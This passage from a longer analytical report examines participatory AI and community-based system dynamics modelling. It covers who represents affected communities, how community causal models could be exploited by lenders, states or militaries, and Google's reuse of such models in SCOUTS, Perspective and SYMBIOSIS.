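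Himmelreich also argues that public participation in AI duplicates existing institutions, and that making government administration more democratic would do more good. This argument is persuasive where a regulator examines how companies formulate problems, but less so for software that outsiders can rarely inspect, such as the health-care algorithm.

### Who speaks for the people affected

In practice, a company shares decisions with a few members of a community, who may not represent the rest. In *Elite Capture* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes how the better-off members of a group come to control resources and attention meant for the whole group. He criticises deferring to whichever members of a marginalised group are present at a discussion, because those who get to take part are often among the group's more advantaged members. At a workshop on debt, the borrower who can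 come on a weekday and speak confidently to bankers may be the one with the least trouble repaying.

The usual ways of recruiting people make this more likely. Kim and colleagues found that researchers typically started the process and mostly reached participants through organisations. They tended to recruit people who would use the system or label its data. One project left out patients because its tool was for health-care workers. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks, though one often approached strangers to avoid "talking to the same people with the same interests". Another left out a group because the necessary approvals might have added years to the study, and later regretted it.

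CBSD projects have a similar weakness. Felmingham and colleagues checked whether each of the 34 articles they reviewed had a recruitment strategy that suited its aims. They answered yes for 20, no for two and "cannot tell" for the other 12.

One alternative is to work with organisations that already act on behalf of the people affected. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines software that advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on who qualifies for welfare benefits. The participants were four municipal employees, two staff of a municipal ombudsman (who mediates between citizens and the city) and two members of civil society organisations. No welfare claimants took part. Six of the eight participants added to a map of how the city runs and oversees the software.

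The civil society staff were good at finding gaps. They noticed that a freedom-of-information request would be too difficult for most citizens, and they asked what happened to reports of errors. The researchers found that the city did not track error rates. The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map. One said their work was more about "the human interest", and the other noted that the map showed only one human connection, between citizen and caseworker. The researchers concluded that such maps cannot capture the human story and are unlikely to address the concerns of affected citizens.

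How much it matters whether participants represent others depends on why they are taking part. If the aim is knowledge, an unrepresentative participant can still point out a missing cause for others to test. If the aim is fairness, the company owes a return to whoever did the work, typical or not. But if the aim is self-determination, participants need the authority to speak for others. Dutch ombudsmen have a mandate from the city council, which residents elect, but welfare claimants did not choose the ombudsmen. Civil society organisations have no formal authority over the city.

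Táíwò proposes countering elite capture by building institutions and judging them by what they achieve, instead of deferring to whoever happens to be present. For a community partner, this might mean elected representatives who report back to members and whom members can replace. This takes much more work than finding eight willing people, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

### Approval for a system that should not exist

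Even well-chosen representatives may arrive after the company has decided whether to build the system at all, which is the decision they care about most. Critics of international development raised similar problems long before the current interest in participatory AI. *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001), a collection edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari, argued that participatory exercises could override existing ways of making decisions and strengthen people who were already powerful. In one chapter, David Mosse described a farming project in India where villagers' stated needs came to match what the project could supply, which let its planners present their own plans as local demand. People at a software company's workshop might likewise describe the problems that software can solve.

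Bondre's commentary on participatory AI gives an example from job placement services in Denmark. Data scientists initially assumed they would build an algorithm to profile individual jobseekers, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation. Bondre argues that even in well-designed projects, people struggle to conclude "don't build this", because funding, deadlines and careers depend on delivering a system. By some of the usual measures of group model building, a workshop would count as a success if it produced consensus on a harmful system and commitment to it.

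Supporters can reply that this is an objection to weak participation, and that partners with the power to refuse are much harder to use in this way. Gao and colleagues left open whether to build an AI tool, and asked participants about their fears as well as their hopes. A university team with no product to sell could do this more easily than most companies could.

The power to refuse does not completely remove the problem. A lender could announce that it had worked with borrowers for a year without mentioning that they voted against the result. The risk is greater with consultation, which may be all that the knowledge argument requires, because consultation gives people no power to stop the system. People may sometimes do better to stay away and campaign against a system from outside, and anyone who believes in self-determination has to accept that choice.

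## How a model of a group's vulnerabilities could be exploited

People who take part in a modelling project reveal things its sponsor wouldn't learn from them if they stayed away, such as what makes them trust a doctor, ignore a letter or fall behind on a loan. Someone could use this knowledge of what the group needs or fears to gain something at its expense. Martin and colleagues warn of this but cite no case of it happening with a CBSD model, so the argument for taking the risk seriously depends on how such models work and on what people have done with similar knowledge.

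### What a causal model adds to a prediction

A lender can use a predictive model to identify borrowers who will probably default. A causal model suggests what would make them more or less likely to default, and how soon. It can also reveal leverage points, where a small change to the system has a large or lasting effect. Anyone able to make such a change can use it for any purpose.

Suppose a resident draws an arrow from fear of debt collectors to unanswered letters. A lender that wants to help could write friendlier letters or send someone borrowers trust. A less scrupulous lender could keep sending frightening letters, charge a fee for each one left unanswered, and then win in court because the borrower didn't turn up.

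Someone could also exploit knowledge of the delays. In the simplified lending model, defaults fall only temporarily after a switch to longer loans. A lender that knew this could advertise the early figures as proof that longer loans keep people out of trouble, and sign up new borrowers before defaults rose again.

A large company can learn about some of a group's vulnerabilities without holding a workshop. It can send two versions of a letter to thousands of customers and keep the one that brings in more money. Such a test shows what works but seldom why, and it covers only what the company has thought of trying. A community's model would help an exploiter most where it contains reasons that the company's records lack. A well-meaning company would consult the community to learn those same reasons, so a model that is more useful for good purposes also tends to be more dangerous.

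### Who might misuse it

The danger also depends on who holds the model. In the hypothetical water company's diagram, late fees increase debts and lead to more missed payments. The company sponsored the project, and its analysts heard the discussions behind the diagram, so they know more than it shows. The company can act on that knowledge immediately by changing its fees or disconnection rules. However, it must keep dealing with the residents, and bad publicity could hurt it.

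A later buyer might have no such ties. A debt collector that bought the company's unpaid accounts and received the model with them would not have met the residents or promised them anything.

If the company published the diagram, anyone could read it, including a payday lender, which makes small, expensive loans to cover borrowers until their next wages. The lender would learn that households are short of money just after a late fee. In a district where most bills fall due in the same week, it could time its advertising to that shortage without seeing any customer records.

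A state can demand the model from its owner, combine it with tax or police records, and use force. It might want the model for a good purpose, such as capping late fees. But if residents had explained that many families share their bills with relatives who lack immigration papers, an immigration agency could use that explanation to decide which streets to search.

### Raising trust without improving care

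The health diagnosis model gives a more detailed example. In the simulation, a publicity campaign increased trust by making people remember successful treatment for longer. Kuhlberg and colleagues also mention the possibility of reducing the memory of deaths but did not test it.

The long-run formula for remembered experiences shows roughly how tempting this could be. The table compares changes in memory with improvements in treatment that would have the same effect. It assumes that half of all treatments succeed at first and that the number of treatments stays constant, whereas the full simulation lets that number vary.

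| Change | Treatments that succeed | Good experiences as a share of those remembered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% |
| People remember successes for 8 years instead of 5 | 50% | 44% |
| People remember deaths for 5 years instead of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Treatment improves | 61.5% | 44% |
| Treatment improves further | 66.7% | 50% |

Under these assumptions, a hospital would gain as much by getting people to forget deaths twice as fast as by raising its success rate from a half to two-thirds. It could try to make people forget faster by settling lawsuits in secret or resisting a public inquiry, and either might cost less than improving treatment.

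Kuhlberg and colleagues say their model excludes the quality of treatment, although it includes a fixed chance that treatment succeeds. The simulation therefore would not show that a hospital had failed to earn the extra trust. If doctors at a hospital still mistreat Black patients, distrust is a sensible precaution, and a campaign that weakens it leaves those patients less protected.

More trust would also bring in more patients for screening, which would produce more training data. A developer that lacked data from Black patients could sponsor stories about successful treatment and collect data from the people who came forward.

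Some of those people would benefit, since slightly more people with the illness received treatment in the simulation. Kuhlberg and colleagues chose the campaign because it resembles ordinary public health marketing, and a hospital with good results has good reason to publicise them. The campaign is exploitative if the hospital knows that its care does not justify the trust, or if the developer keeps nearly all the value of the data.

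### When both policies make the same profit

In the lending model, lowering the credit threshold and lengthening loans were almost equally profitable, but longer loans improved Group B's credit scores much more. A lender with the model could see this, choose the lower threshold anyway, and publish only the graph of profits.

It would gain little from doing so, though slightly less paperwork could be reason enough when profits are equal. It is also not clear that the lower threshold would harm Group B, which fared about the same with no policy.

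Longer loans look kinder but give a lender more scope for exploitation. In the simplified model, extending the term from five years to ten eventually doubles the number of borrowers from 500 to 1,000. If each pays $1,000 a month, the figure that Martin and colleagues use, the lender's yearly income from payments rises from $6 million to $12 million. The increase would be smaller if monthly payments fell with the longer term, as they often would. The lender could still describe the policy as relief for struggling borrowers and cite their higher credit scores as evidence, even though they would spend twice as long in debt.

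### Causal models of civilians in wartime

The closest analogues come from counterinsurgency, the effort to defeat an armed movement that hides among civilians. The US Army and Marine Corps issued a manual on it in December 2006, and modellers soon turned its advice into diagrams. In *Approaches to Modeling Insurgency*, Kott and Skarin (2016) call system dynamics arguably the most popular technique in this field. They describe a causal loop diagram of the Iraqi insurgency that Pierson drew in 2008, based closely on the manual.

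*Dynamic Planning for COIN in Afghanistan*, a set of slides copyrighted in 2009, applies the same approach to counterinsurgency ("COIN") in Afghanistan. It divides civilians into five stocks, ranging from active supporters of the government to active supporters of the insurgency. The presenter's notes introduce them as "our target, the population".

In an early version of the diagram, people's satisfaction depends on how the services they receive compare with those they expect. Psychological operations (messages designed to influence people) can change these expectations. A commander could therefore increase satisfaction by persuading people to expect less, much as a hospital could increase trust without improving care. Another assumption in the slides is that bad news spreads more strongly by word of mouth than good news. Participants in the health project had a similar theory about memories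 of deaths.

The presenter's notes say that the military must ask civilians which services matter, because the answer depends on what the civilians want. This would be real consultation, but civilians would have no say in how the military used their answers. Another slide says that hostility between groups may suggest "reinforcing or widening seams", meaning the divisions between them. The slide does not make clear whether this is a tactic for the insurgents or for their opponents.

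In *Modeling Insurgencies and Counterinsurgencies*, Anderson (2009) built a simulation from the same manual and compared part of it with records of the Anglo-Irish War of 1919 to 1921. The government did best in the simulation when it addressed popular grievances and had the right balance of combat and intelligence troops. These policies worked even better when combined with jobs for young men and effective propaganda. In Anderson's account, soldiers could gather intelligence by holding dental clinics or helping with construction. A villager who chatted to a soldier at a clinic might not have known that the conversation would help combat patrols find their targets.

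An outsider's accurate model can also benefit civilians. In Anderson's simulation, combat patrols that harm bystanders reduce support for the government and produce more insurgents, which gives commanders a practical reason for restraint. Addressing people's grievances might leave them better off, whatever the government's motive.

Militaries have also found complicated models hard to use. In the summer of 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who led American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, saw a slide of the full diagram, which looked like a bowl of spaghetti. According to a *New York Times* article excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is PowerPoint* (2010), he remarked, "When we understand that slide, we'll have won the war," and the room laughed.

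*Policy Simulation in a Warzone* (Lofdahl, 2013) describes a more useful model. From August 2011 to February 2012, a system dynamics team worked for the US special operations command in Afghanistan, which was training villagers as local police. After several months, the team realised that officers would not accept complex or abstract analysis, so it drew a single line of stocks leading from the population to recruits to police. This prompted discussion of how many men were available, how many had other work, and how many were too afraid of the Taliban to volunteer. The team also sorted districts by their progress and recommended starting with those where recruitment was going well or fairly well.

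Martin and colleagues worry about models that reflect vulnerabilities "very precisely and explicitly". Lofdahl's experience suggests that a powerful organisation can act on much less detail, such as a rough idea of who is available, who is afraid and where they live. Leaving out equations and exact numbers would therefore protect a community only to a limited extent.

Unlike CBSD models, these military models drew mainly on doctrine, history and military data, and nobody had promised Afghans a partnership. These accounts do not link any particular harm to a diagram, but they are evidence that armed forces want to know what influences a population and that system dynamics can help to organise the answer.

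Some planners also wanted the kind of detail that communities supply. Hartley (2008), in *Human, Social, Cultural Behavior (HSCB) Modeling Workshop I*, reports on a meeting of about 120 people at the US National Defense University. The meeting called for studies of what influences civilians' attitudes and behaviour, taking account of their ethnic, tribal and religious ties. The report lists building small models from "thick ethnographies", detailed descriptions of how people live, as a future task. It acknowledges that many social scientists thought it unethical to work with the Department of Defense, and recommends "a compelling narrative" about the value of doing so.

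A CBSD project could produce something close to what this workshop wanted. Martin and colleagues cite a 2016 study of mental health in Afghanistan as one example of the method's usefulness. The study aimed to improve care, but a causal model of what distresses Afghans could also interest someone planning psychological operations there.

### Recruiting students through their troubles

Companies have profited from knowing people's vulnerabilities without any diagram of them. In 2012, the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee published a report by its majority staff on for-profit colleges. Bruenig (2012), in *Explosive for-profit school report details horrific exploitation*, quotes the report's account of a training manual for recruiters at Vatterott, one of these colleges. The manual listed kinds of people to recruit, beginning with mothers on welfare and pregnant women.

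Other colleges taught recruiters how to use an applicant's unhappiness. A senator's speech in the Congressional Record (2011) describes a sequence of questions used at ITT, another college company, that ended by asking applicants what they were willing to do to change their situation, or whether they were just going to give up on it. According to the speech, a 2009 manual from Kaplan University also encouraged recruiters to focus on pain and fear.

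These manuals relied on the simple causal theory that people who feel trapped will enrol if a recruiter makes them dwell on that feeling and then offers a way out. A counsellor could use the same theory to help them, perhaps by suggesting a cheaper course at a public college.

The Senate HELP Committee's *For-Profit College Investigation* examined 30 companies. More than a million students started at their colleges between 2008 and 2009, and 54% had left without a degree or certificate by mid-2010. Recruiting methods may not have caused this, because students also drop out over money, work and poor teaching. The colleges could collect fees even from people who gained little from enrolling.

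Recruiters learned about each applicant by talking to them, and nobody had asked a community to help model its problems. The example is still closer to commercial machine learning than the military examples, because the companies wanted customers, who came voluntarily. It also suggests that businesses can discover a group's weak points on their own. Where they already have, a community loses little by putting the same knowledge in a model, which might help its members recognise the tactic.

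### Harm without names

Vatterott's recruiters needed to speak to individuals, but a state can harm a group without first knowing anyone's name. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau gave the army tables from the 1940 census showing where people of Japanese ancestry lived. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson documented this in *After Pearl Harbor* (2000). Some of the tables showed individual city blocks, and the army used them to plan the forced removal of more than 100,000 people from the West Coast. Seltzer and Anderson later found that the bureau had also given the authorities some names and addresses, but planners could use the tables without them.

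A table of residents is much simpler than a causal model because it shows only where people are. Even so, the government used it against people who had answered the census for ordinary peacetime purposes. Promises to keep individual answers confidential did not prevent this use of the totals.

Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities is a group-level harm, which people suffer as members of the group even if nobody can identify them individually. Removing names protects people by breaking the link between a record and a person, but a system dynamics model usually contains no personal records. Its variables are totals and averages, such as the number of people with a loan or the average trust in doctors, which are what someone exploiting the group would want.

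Stronger privacy methods have the same limit. Differential privacy, one of the strictest, adds random noise to a calculation so that its result hardly depends on any one person's data. For a calculation M and two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, it requires that for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In differential privacy, the smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about a particular person from the result. Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then charge a smoker more, even if he took no part in the study. Differential privacy does not prevent this, and Dwork and Roth do not count it as a breach of his privacy, because the insurer would have learned the same thing without his data.

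A borrower who never attended a workshop is in the same position as the smoker. If 20 residents explain why people in their district miss payments, a lender can apply that explanation to everyone who lives there. The 20 can consent to the use of their own words, but it is harder to see how they could consent for their neighbours.

*Group Privacy* (2017), a collection edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, considers whether groups need protection in their own right. One difficulty is that software often sorts people into groups they do not know exist, such as customers likely to accept a high price, so they cannot organise to object. Residents of a district at least know they share an interest, but they would still have to decide who could speak for them, which is as hard for privacy as for participation.

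### When the portrait itself does harm

A study can harm a group by describing it badly, even if nobody uses the findings to manipulate its members. In January 1980, the *New York Times* reported on a study of drinking among Inupiat people in Barrow, Alaska, under the headline "Alcohol Plagues Eskimos". Such publicity can shame a whole town without naming any individual drinkers.

Researchers often document a community's pain and loss in the hope that powerful people will put things right. Eve Tuck, an Unangax̂ scholar of education, called this damage-centred research and criticised it in *Suspending Damage* (2009), an open letter to communities. She argued that the promised help often fails to come, while the community is left thinking of itself as broken. Without denying that oppression causes real harm, she asked communities to suspend this kind of research and proposed an alternative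 based on desire, which would include people's hopes, knowledge and contradictory choices alongside their losses.

Parts of the health diagnosis model fit her description. It represents Black Americans mainly by what they lack or have lost, and they do little in it to help themselves or one another beyond questioning a wrong diagnosis. A reader could conclude that their distrust was the problem. But the model traces much of that distrust to deaths that better medical care could have prevented, so it does not imply that patients are to blame for their treatment.

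CBSD can record a community's hopes and strengths, as Tuck wanted. A reference mode can show the future that people hope for, and a group can include churches, friendships and tenants' associations in its diagram. But information about strengths can be as sensitive as information about weaknesses. If borrowers explain that relatives help them through a bad month, a lender learns that there is more money to collect. A landlord could use tenants' diagram of how they organised a rent strike to decide whom to evict first.

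### Would partnership prevent it?

Martin and colleagues write that preventing exploitation requires working with community members as partners. Partners might notice a misuse that researchers had missed, refuse to describe something, or object before the model was shared outside the project. Their power to prevent misuse would depend on who wanted to misuse the model.

| Possible misuser | What partners might do beforehand | What they could not do later |
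|---|---|---|
| The sponsor | Obtain a veto over new uses | Make analysts forget what they heard |
| A later buyer | Insist that the agreement bind any new owner | Count on being able to afford a lawsuit |
| A reader of the published model | Remove sensitive links before publication | Recall every copy |
| A state | Decide not to record something | Count on being able to refuse a demand backed by force |

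Partnership is therefore not enough to prevent exploitation. It offers the most protection against the sponsor, which has a reason to keep the agreement it made, and the least against a state, which may be able to override any agreement between a company and its residents. Some partners might also misuse the model themselves. For example, homeowners on the residents' association could use what tenants had said about unpaid rent to decide whom to accept as a neighbour.

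Preventing exploitation also doesn't require partnership. A law could forbid lenders to use such models when setting fees, whether or not borrowers had any control over the project. A researcher could interview people as informants, then destroy the findings after concluding that they were too dangerous. A company could decide not to build the model.

Martin and colleagues might reply that informants in these cases depend on someone else's foresight and goodwill. This is a good reason to give residents the power to object, because they may be the only people who realise what an arrow in the model could reveal. But it supports only the claim that partnership makes exploitation less likely when partners can block a use and the sponsor has to respect their decision, which is weaker than what Martin and colleagues claim. Even that claim needs evidence, and they do not compare projects that had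 partners with projects that had only informants.

Partnership could also increase the risk. People often protect themselves from researchers by saying little, and they may say more once they feel they are among partners, as seems to have happened on the health project's small calls. Successful training could increase the risk too, if it makes people's models more precise and precise models are the more dangerous ones.

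Treating community members as partners rather than informants reduces the expected harm from misuse of the model only if the chance of misuse falls by a larger factor than the potential damage grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model built with informants has a 10% chance of misuse, which would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units. If partnership cuts the chance to 5%, but people reveal so much more that misuse would do 300 units of harm, the expected harm rises to 15 units.

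Partners can limit the damage by leaving things out, but this also withholds information from honest users of the model. The group that drew the arrow from fear of debt collectors to unanswered letters could remove it before the lender saw the diagram. A dishonest lender would then have one less way to trap people into paying fees, but an honest lender, seeing the same diagram, might conclude that borrowers who do not answer its letters have simply decided not to pay.

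## What happens when a company stores and reuses community models

Community partners can remove an arrow from a diagram only while they control the copies. Once a company has a copy, people who never attended the workshop can describe it in their own words, store it in a database or train software on it. Google helped bring CBSD into machine learning, and what it has published about its later plans shows what such reuse could involve.

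### Google's plan for knowledge of society

Donald Martin, the first author of both 2020 papers, went on to lead a Google Research team called Societal Context Understanding Tools and Solutions (SCOUTS). In a 2023 post on the company's research blog, he set out the team's plans and argued that developers tend to understand social problems through numbers, while people who live with them understand them through experience. SCOUTS wanted to give developers "community-validated and structured knowledge" that they could consult while designing a product.

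Structured knowledge follows a fixed scheme so software can store and search it. The SCOUTS scheme divides society into agents (people and institutions), precepts (the beliefs, values and biases that guide them) and artifacts (what their behaviour produces, including language, data and products). A causal theory is a precept, so the team could store a resident's belief that fear of debt collectors leads to unanswered letters. A lending company's developers could then look it up without meeting a borrower.

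Martin wrote that SCOUTS needed "participatory, non-extractive methods" for collecting this knowledge, but he did not define "non-extractive". If extraction means taking people's knowledge for others' purposes without shared control or a fair return, a respectful workshop is not enough to avoid it, because the company could still decide alone who uses the results. Martin acknowledged that it was an open question how to collect causal theories ethically and turn them into structured knowledge.

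It is unclear whether SCOUTS is still active. An undated Google Research page describes the team in the present tense, which is weak evidence either way. Martin and two colleagues at Google Research published a related project, SYMBIOSIS, in 2025.

### What reached the toxicity classifier

Martin's example of the approach in a real product was Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective scores online comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion. It launched in 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

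In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. A classifier can learn this mistake if most of the training comments that contain the word "gay" are abusive. Developers can correct it by adding harmless comments that use the same word, but they first need to know which words to look for.

SCOUTS helped the Perspective team with identity terms. Croak (2023), in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, reported that Google had given the team data on terms for ethnicity, religion, age, gender and sexual orientation, including their connotations, in several languages. According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, Jigsaw used the SCOUTS repository to supplement and balance its training data, which made its list of terms more current and complete. Neither account gives a figure for how much bias fell or mentions a causal model or a community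 workshop.

A similar resource shows how such data can be compiled without either. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) describe a collection of 15,123 identity terms, although they do not say that Jigsaw used it. They took the first terms from United Nations tables, a political science coding scheme, Wikipedia and the glossaries of two LGBTQ organisations. Linguistic experts and other contributors then added variants, looked up meanings and marked each sense as neutral or pejorative. Contributors could also record their own beliefs about usage that the published sources had missed. This is what Sloane and colleagues call participation as work.

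The Perspective project is therefore poor evidence that CBSD improves products. The project may well have made the classifier fairer, but a good list of words can do that even if no one diagrams feedback loops.

Perspective also shows how much a fixed format can leave out. A resident might explain that a word is friendly between neighbours but threatening from a stranger. A dictionary can store both senses, but Perspective scored each comment without information about who had written it or to whom. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it scored reclaimed slurs as too toxic and labelled replies opposing hate as hateful.

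People outside Jigsaw had little control over Perspective, even if they relied on it. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool and found that Jigsaw had retrained the classifier without version numbers or a log of changes. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a safety benchmark. Researchers could detect such changes by rescoring the same text later, but people who had supplied knowledge for the training data would have had no comparable way to find out what happened to it.

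Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will close on 31 December. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool and a change in Jigsaw's mission. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service. It does not say in the notice what will happen to the data behind Perspective.

### Two descriptions of the health model

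Retelling a causal model can also change its apparent purpose, even if its causal links stay the same. Participants in the Data for Black Lives calls had moved the health diagnosis model's focus from the algorithm's accuracy to the share of ill people who receive effective treatment. In his 2023 post, Martin presented the model as a causal theory of the "data gap", meaning the shortage of training data from marginalised groups. In his account, building trust in medical care was the main way to increase screening, which would generate the missing data.

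The two descriptions imply different measures of success. In the simulation, 15% more screening only slightly increased the share of Black Americans who were treated. If each screening supplied a training sample, the same campaign would at first provide up to 15% more data, so it would look successful to someone measuring data rather than treatment. Better insurance might do more to increase treatment, but it would be harder to recognise as a solution to a data shortage.

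This is a good reason to call the retelling a change of purpose. Participants chose treatment as the goal, and data was one means of reaching it, but Martin's description made data the problem to solve. Partners would share in that decision because it concerns what the model is for, but Martin does not mention asking the participants.

There are also good reasons not to call it one. The calls began as a discussion of racial bias in medical AI, and training data had its own sector in the finished model. One of the three policies the organisers tested was to keep collecting data, and it increased treatment. Martin's diagram still included trust and patients' outcomes, and he described the wider aim as fairer health care. A short blog post for people who work on AI would naturally start with the part of the model they could influence.

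On balance, the 2023 post changed which problem the model was supposed to explain, but there is no evidence that it changed what anyone did with the model. The model's purpose would change in practice if a product team used the diagram to gather more data from Black patients but did nothing about whether they could get treatment. Someone who read only the post could not know that participants had objected to a narrower question about the algorithm.

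### A library of models

SYMBIOSIS would make this kind of rereading much easier. Sethi, Martin and Klu (2025), in *SYMBIOSIS*, describe a platform that collects system dynamics models and lets people explore them in ordinary language. They say it is rooted in CBSD. It works in several stages:

1. A program called a parser reads model files attached to research papers in public databases. It extracts the variables, causal links and parameters and puts them into a searchable repository.
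2. A classifier labels each paper by the United Nations development goals it concerns, such as health or education. In tests, 86% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it found 67% of those it should have assigned.
3. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reads pictures of causal loop diagrams and lists their variables, arrows, signs and loops as structured data.
4. A chat assistant, or co-pilot, answers questions about a stored model. It can also draft a new one from a written description of a problem.

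Sethi and colleagues hope that machine learning developers will use the platform to explore "existing community knowledge" without first learning the notation. They also want community practitioners to use it, since much modelling software is expensive and hard to learn. A tenants' association, for example, would benefit from being able to find another city's model of rising rents, ask questions about it in plain language and adapt it.

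However, experts build many published system dynamics models without a community's involvement, as Forrester's group did with *Urban Dynamics*. A repository that stores both kinds of model needs to label them clearly, or a developer could mistake an expert's theory for one from a residents' workshop. Even a workshop's diagram may be a researcher's merged version that hides disagreements among the participants.

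The platform's accuracy is also uncertain. Sethi and colleagues found that Gemini had limited success reading diagrams and thought a smaller model trained for the task would do better. They had asked Gemini to locate each element as part of its reasoning, but could not check whether it had done so. They gave the co-pilot only "cursory tests", although they warned that language models often make things up. If the co-pilot reversed one sign in the health model, a developer could read that trust keeps people away from screening.

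The paper proposes using the collected community models to fine-tune conversational AI, which means training an existing language model further on selected material, so that it takes in community perspectives and gives better answers on social topics. Fine-tuning would also make a contributor's knowledge much harder to trace or withdraw. An administrator can delete a diagram from a repository, but once a language model has been trained on the diagram, it may be impossible to tell which answers depend on it, and the surest way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it.

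Sethi and colleagues do not discuss whether the people whose workshops produced these models agreed to their reuse. The papers were already public, so the researchers may have had the legal right to use them. But someone who agreed in 2015 to take part in a public health study could hardly have foreseen that a company might train a chatbot on the result. The researchers also leave open whether contributors should have a say in that use, although they see contributors' knowledge as the reason the platform would be valuable.

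### Models drafted by machine

A company might not need a library if a language model could draft the causal model directly. The newest detailed results come from Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), who compared seven language models from Google and Anthropic in *BEAMS*, an open project that tests AI tools for modelling. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the seven.

| Task | Causal loop diagrams | Simulation models |
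|---|---|---|
| Translate stated causes into a model | 20 to 24 of 24 tests | 7 to 8 of 9 |
| Add to a model without damaging it | 5 to 8 of 8 | 4 to 8 of 9 |
| Follow instructions about size and content | 12 to 16 of 18 | 6 to 12 of 18 |
| Include the causes that experts consider essential | 0 to 1 of 3 | 1 to 2 of 3 |
| Correct errors in a model | Not tested | 0 to 3 of 7 |

The translation tests use invented nouns, so a language model cannot rely on its training data and has to follow the text. The tests of essential causes describe a real situation, such as a pandemic, and check whether the draft contains every variable and link that experts consider central. When drawing diagrams, all seven models did much worse on these tests than on the translation tests. Leitch ran the same three diagram tests and found three other models that passed two of them.

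Three tests are too few for firm conclusions, and developers have since released stronger models that may do better. Metcalf and Schoenberg also found that newer and more expensive models did not consistently beat older ones. They advise users to describe the system in detail, including its variables, suspected feedback loops and boundaries. The people best placed to give that description may be the community members the company hoped to avoid consulting.

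Experts set the answers, so a language model could get a perfect score by reproducing what specialists believe about an epidemic while omitting what patients know. The BEAMS project has adopted the principle that tools should provide information without bias or stereotypes, but it has not yet built a test for this. It is considering testing whether a tool can express alternative perspectives.

Many different system dynamics models can be valid for the same text, as *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) explains, so there is often no single right model to test against. A model drafted by a language model therefore already contains choices about what matters that a group would otherwise have argued over.

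A language model may also fit a story into a familiar pattern. *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling* (Botello, Llinas and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three textbook stories, each built around a standard feedback pattern. GPT-4o identified two of the patterns but repeatedly misidentified the third as a similar one until the researchers supplied definitions. A resident whose account did not match any familiar pattern would need to be able to reject a plausible draft.

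Language models did better in BEAMS when they discussed existing models. The best found and explained every error in seven tests, and the weakest found five. This could help residents if a modeller replaced their feedback loop with a fixed number, because they could ask an assistant what the change had done without having to read the equations. Metcalf and Schoenberg want AI to complement people in this way, not replace them.

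### Simulated participants

Some researchers and companies propose going further and having language models play the participants. For example, a developer could ask a model to answer as a Black woman who distrusts doctors, then build a diagram from the replies. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), Agnew, Bergman and colleagues reviewed proposals to replace human participants and found that the usual motives were to save money and to make data more diverse. They argued that substitution conflicts with the reasons for involving people, which include representing them and giving them influence.

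Later tests have given mixed results on accuracy. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models' answers often resembled what outsiders think of a group more than what its members say about themselves. They also varied less than people's answers. Both would be serious faults in a causal model of a community, which needs the members' own theories and their disagreements.

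Park, Zou and colleagues got better results in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) by interviewing 1,052 people for two hours each and giving a language model the transcripts. The simulations matched participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This suggests that simulations can be quite faithful when they start from real interviews, although survey answers are easier to predict than objections to an unfamiliar diagram.

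Participants would still have to give the interviews, but this success could reduce their control. A company that kept the transcripts could question a person's stand-in for years about late fees, medical trials or anything else, including subjects the person would have refused to discuss.

How much is lost depends on why participation mattered. If it mattered only as a source of knowledge, a simulation might be a reasonable first step. A good language model, asked to criticise the health project's first diagram, might well have pointed out that accurate diagnosis is not the same as treatment. The organisers could then have spent the first call on harder questions. But a simulated patient needs no fair return and has no life that the system affects, so simulating patients cannot satisfy real patients' claims to payment or to a say. A simulated patient also cannot teach others in the community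 to build the next model, as a real participant could.

### What participation looks like inside companies

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain why reuse and simulation appeal to companies. It reports interviews with 12 industry practitioners and experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees generally thought that participation could make AI more beneficial, but they found it expensive and scattered across separate teams. They also worried about exploiting people and saw little incentive for companies to be open about what they did. The researchers concluded that the labs' participation projects gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs.

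Kallina, Bohné and Singh reached a similar conclusion with a larger sample in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025). They analysed 56 guidance documents on responsible AI, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. The documents recommended involving people to redistribute power, foresee risks and improve public oversight, among other aims. Practitioners often involved people, but mainly to give customers what they wanted or to comply with rules.

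Practitioners in both studies volunteered and described their own work, so neither study measured how common any practice is across the industry. People who care about participation may have been more likely to volunteer, in which case ordinary practice could be worse. The studies did not examine SCOUTS, which had staff who knew CBSD well and a leader who believed in it. Even so, the health project ended without any product team using its model.

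A repository lets one group run the workshops and everyone else consult the results, which seems sensible if participation is expensive and no team has it as its main job. But it saves resources because teams don't go back to the participants, and going back is how participants would learn about a new use and have a chance to object.

### The companies' case for scale

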